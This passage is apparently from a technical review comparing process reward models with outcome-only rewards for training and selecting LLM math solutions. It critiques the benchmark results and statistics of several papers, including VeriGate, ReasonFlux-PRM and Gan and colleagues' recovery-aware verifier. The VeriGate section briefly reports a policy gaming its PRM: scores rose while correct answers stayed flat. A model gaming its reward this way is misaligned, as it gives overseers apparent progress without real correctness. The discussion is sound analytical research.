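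| Training | *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 36.4 | +3.8 |
| Training | *ReasonFlux-PRM*, 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3 | 61.3 | +5.0 |
| Training | Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.3 | 38.2 | −2.1 |
| Training | Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model, AIME 2024 only | 42–44 | about 49 at its peak | +5 to +7 |
| Training | Palandye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.8 | 63.7 | +10.0 |

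### Choosing among finished answers

For selection, Gan and colleagues had six models write 8 to 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem. The outcome value model in the table was trained to predict, at every step, whether the whole solution would be right, so its target is "right" for all six steps of the divisibility trace and "wrong" for every step of the trace that ends at 53.

The recovery-aware verifier did at least as well as this value model for all six answer-writing models, so its lead may be real. But the half-point lead is only two or three problems in 500, and it shrinks to 0.2 points against the same verifier trained without step labels. Someone who needs a verifier only to choose among finished answers would lose very little by training it on outcomes alone.

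A standard PRM, trained only on step labels, averaged 69.1%, almost five points below the outcome value model. The gap was widest on answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. There, the PRM picked a correct answer 46.0% of the time, below the 51.6% expected from picking at random. The outcome value model reached 62.4% and the recovery-aware verifier 63.3%.

A PRM that penalises repaired solutions would produce this pattern, but unfinished answers could also explain it. This model's success rate of 51.6% is suspiciously low, since the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.8%. Many of the answers may have hit a length limit, in which case the verifiers may differ mainly in how well they spot unfinished answers.

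*ReasonFlux-PRM* reports an average gain of 6.3% from Best-of-N selection. In selecting among answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, Skywork-PRM-7B and a majority vote, and its advantage grew with the number of answers. None of these alternatives was an outcome-trained verifier, so the result doesn't show whether scoring the steps works better than scoring only the outcome.

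### Guiding a search and locating errors

The recovery-aware verifier did better than the outcome value model in search, even though search should suit a value model well because it depends on predicting where an unfinished solution is likely to lead. In beam search on MATH-500, the verifier's lead grew from 2.9 points with four candidate continuations per partial solution to 4.9 points with twelve. On Gaokao, a set of Chinese college entrance problems, the lead was 1.8 points with four candidates, 1.0 with eight and 4.9 with twelve.

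These figures are for verifiers built on Qwen3-4B. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average lead across the same six settings fell from 3.2 points to 1.0. Developers using a small verifier can therefore expect a smaller gain from step labels.

The largest gaps are in locating errors, which outcome labels don't identify. Even so, when both models learned from outcomes alone, Gan and colleagues' verifier scored 56.2 on ProcessBench and the outcome value model scored 37.6. This is probably because the value model has to treat s3 as correct whenever the trace reaches 47, while the two-state verifier can attribute the 47 to a later repair.

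Adding step labels raised the score from 56.2 to 65.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has no repair probability but was trained on far more step labels, scored 70.5. For finding first errors, having more step labels seems to matter more than representing recovery. Fan and colleagues' verifier, which writes out its reasoning before it judges, was trained on outcomes alone, without step labels, and scored 85.2.

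### When every sampled answer is wrong

In training, outcome-only rewards have a blind spot on hard problems, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. For a model that solves a problem with probability p and samples G answers, this happens with probability

chance that all are wrong = (1 − p)^G

The chance that all eight answers are wrong is 66% if the model solves the problem 5% of the time, and 92% if it solves it 1% of the time.

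*VeriGate* shows that such groups are common. On the MATH training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got no right answers to 41.7% of the prompts before training and 39.3% after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 79.2% and 77.5%. Ordinary GRPO therefore learned nothing from the reward on more than three quarters of the harder prompts.

*VeriGate*'s method leaves the outcome reward in charge and uses a PRM only in these groups:

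1. The model writes eight answers and a program checks them.
2. If some are right and some are wrong, training proceeds exactly as in GRPO.
3. If all are right, the PRM stays off, since the model has already solved the problem.
4. If all are wrong, the PRM scores every step. The value of a step is its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it.
5. The method subtracts the group's average step value and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each step its own advantage.

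As a side effect, the fourth step can make training favor early reasoning steps over later ones that the PRM scored the same. If every answer in the group has four steps and the PRM scores each step 0.5, the step values are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then reinforces the first two steps and discourages the last two.

*VeriGate* proves that shifting or rescaling all the step values in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged, which blocks one way of gaming the PRM. The proof does not cover adding a constant to each raw step score, which raises early values more than late ones. A PRM that scores every step too high could therefore still distort training.

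The headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. One benchmark, AMC, accounts for 2.1 of the 3.0 points. The larger model's gain on AIME, from 6.67% to 10.00%, comes from solving one more problem.

The gain from adding a PRM also depends on the baseline. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model. Against that baseline, the gain falls from 3.0 points to 1.2.

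The strongest result concerns the gate itself. The table gives average accuracy for the smaller model.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM step scores, used on every group | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| Step-level PRM rewards, used on every group | 21.7 |
| Step-level PRM rewards, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8 |

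Training with either kind of PRM reward did worse than outcome-only training when the PRM was always on, but better when the PRM was used only on groups without a right answer. With the product reward always on, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat, a clear sign of reward gaming.

However, the gate does not make the PRM reliable. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where the method relies on them most. Many correct DAPO-MATH solutions got low scores.

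### A training gain that rests on AIME

Gan and colleagues used the same gate when they trained Qwen3-4B with their recovery-aware verifier, but they rewarded each step with its own score instead of a sum. The trained model averaged 65.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for GRPO. The entire gain came from AIME, where it scored 38.9% and GRPO scored 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 70.7%, compared with 70.9% for GRPO.

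Gan and colleagues do not state how many AIME problems they used. Every AIME score in their comparison matches a whole number of correct answers out of 90, so the difference is 35 correct answers against 21. Every MATH-500 score matches a whole number out of 500. They describe the scores as averages over 16 attempts per problem, but such averages would rarely all match whole numbers, so they may have used fewer attempts.

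If the test had 90 separate problems with one attempt at each, a gap of 14 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. A gated reward should also help most on AIME, since hard problems produce the most groups without a right answer. But the outcome value model, used behind the same gate, got 28 right, seven fewer than the recovery-aware verifier, and that difference could easily be chance.

Results with the other scorers show how much the quality of the step scores matters. A standard PRM lowered the average to 59.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 59.2%, even though training used its scores only for groups in which every answer was wrong. The poor scores on those groups cancelled all the gains from the outcome reward on the others. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer in *VeriGate*'s main experiments, gave 63.3%, 0.3 points above GRPO. This is a partial check on *VeriGate*'s gains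 by a different research team, with a stronger starting model and without the summed step values, and it suggests that the benefit may be small.

Outcome labels also mattered for training the verifier. With equal numbers of step-labelled and outcome-labelled examples, the trained policy averaged about 63.2%, practically no better than GRPO. With nine outcome-labelled examples for each step-labelled one, it averaged about 65.8%.

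### Other rewards in training

ReasonFlux-PRM adds its scores to the outcome reward on every group, with no gate:

reward = (1 − β) × outcome reward + β × verifier's score

ReasonFlux-PRM's gains over outcome-only training, 3.8 and 5.0 points, are among the largest in the table. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the same role by about 3 points with both starting models. However, the outcome-only baseline looks weak. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 56.3% after outcome-only training, while Wang and colleagues measured 58.5% for the same model with no further training. Different test settings could explain this, but outcome-only training may also have gone badly in the *ReasonFlux-PRM* experiment. Measured against 58.5%, the 5.0-point gain would shrink to 2.8 points.

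S2R is closer to a test of rewarding correction, because its process-level version scores attempts and checks separately. Ma and colleagues recommend this version for less capable models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave better final answers when they rewarded only the last attempt. The outcome-only version averaged 40.3%, against 38.2% for the process-level version, and did at least as well on all seven benchmarks. Three AMC problems account for half of the difference. The two versions also calculate advantages differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

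The evidence for RLERR comes from training curves on AIME 2024. A 1.5-billion-parameter model levelled off at 42% to 44% when trained with either the outcome reward or the judge's reflection score alone, and peaked near 49% when trained with both. In their main results, however, Wang and colleagues report 44.2% for the same model after RLERR, which is hard to reconcile with that peak. The highest point on a noisy curve overstates what the method reliably achieves, and at 44.2% the combined reward would have little or no advantage over either part alone. The comparison should also count the compute RLERR uses to run the judge.

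### Matching steps to a reference solution

The largest training gain in the table comes from the smallest model. Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps whose results match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for answers more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They also mixed the two rewards:

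reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

| Weight on the process reward (λ) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8 |

The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since the test has 1,319 problems. But each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap could partly reflect luck in training. The two rewards also use different information, because the process reward uses complete worked solutions and the outcome reward uses only their answers.

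The result at λ = 0.1 fits poorly with the obvious explanation, which is that a tiny model often gets every answer in a group wrong and the process reward still separates better attempts from worse ones. In such a group, the outcome part of the reward is zero, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of 0.1 on the process part, so the mixture gives exactly the same advantages as the process reward alone. Yet the mixture did 4.5 points worse than outcome-only training. Either that run went badly or the process reward helps mainly in groups that already contain some right answers.

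Higher accuracy did not come with better reasoning. On 45 questions, 22% of the process-only model's traces were logically sound, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's, and the process-only traces were further from the reference length. These results contradict the abstract's claim that process rewards lead to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. The process-only model also had a smaller share of matching steps (64% compared with 77%), even though its reward measured that share.

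This reward also gives no credit for a repair. If the reference solution to the divisibility problem calculates 33, 20, 6 and 47, four of the six steps in the repaired trace match it, so the trace gets a reward of 0.67. A clean solution gets 1. The reward distinguishes the repaired trace from the one that ends at 53, but only because s5 and s6 contain the right numbers.

### Separating repair from denser feedback

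Most of the training gains cannot come from recognising repairs. *VeriGate* used conventional PRMs, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model was limited to 512 tokens per answer, leaving little room to make and correct a mistake. ReasonFlux-PRM's training targets reward sound steps after an error without identifying them as repairs. Palandye and colleagues' reward only matches numbers. Denser feedback is the simpler explanation for all three, though weak baselines or extra information may also have helped.

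Gan and colleagues trained the third scorer needed for a fair test, which uses step labels but fixes the repair probability at zero. In beam search, it did no better than the scorer that allows repair but has no step labels (68.9% against 69.5%), so step labels improved the search only when the score could rise again after an error. This is the best numerical evidence that modelling recovery adds something beyond denser feedback, although part of the benefit may come from letting the verifier recover from its own false alarms.

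For error location, the step labels alone account for 8.3 of the 9.6 points gained over the outcome-only version. For selection, the version without the repair probability scored slightly below the outcome-only version.

In training, the version without repair did about as well as GRPO. The full method's advantage is still unlikely to come from rewarding repairs, because the gate applies the verifier only when every answer in a group is wrong. The six-step trace, which recovers and reaches 47, therefore never receives a step reward. The verifier can credit a repair only in a trace that later goes wrong again or contains another mistake. Testing whether rewarding successful recoveries improves training would require scoring groups that contain right answers, where *VeriGate* found that step rewards did more harm than good.
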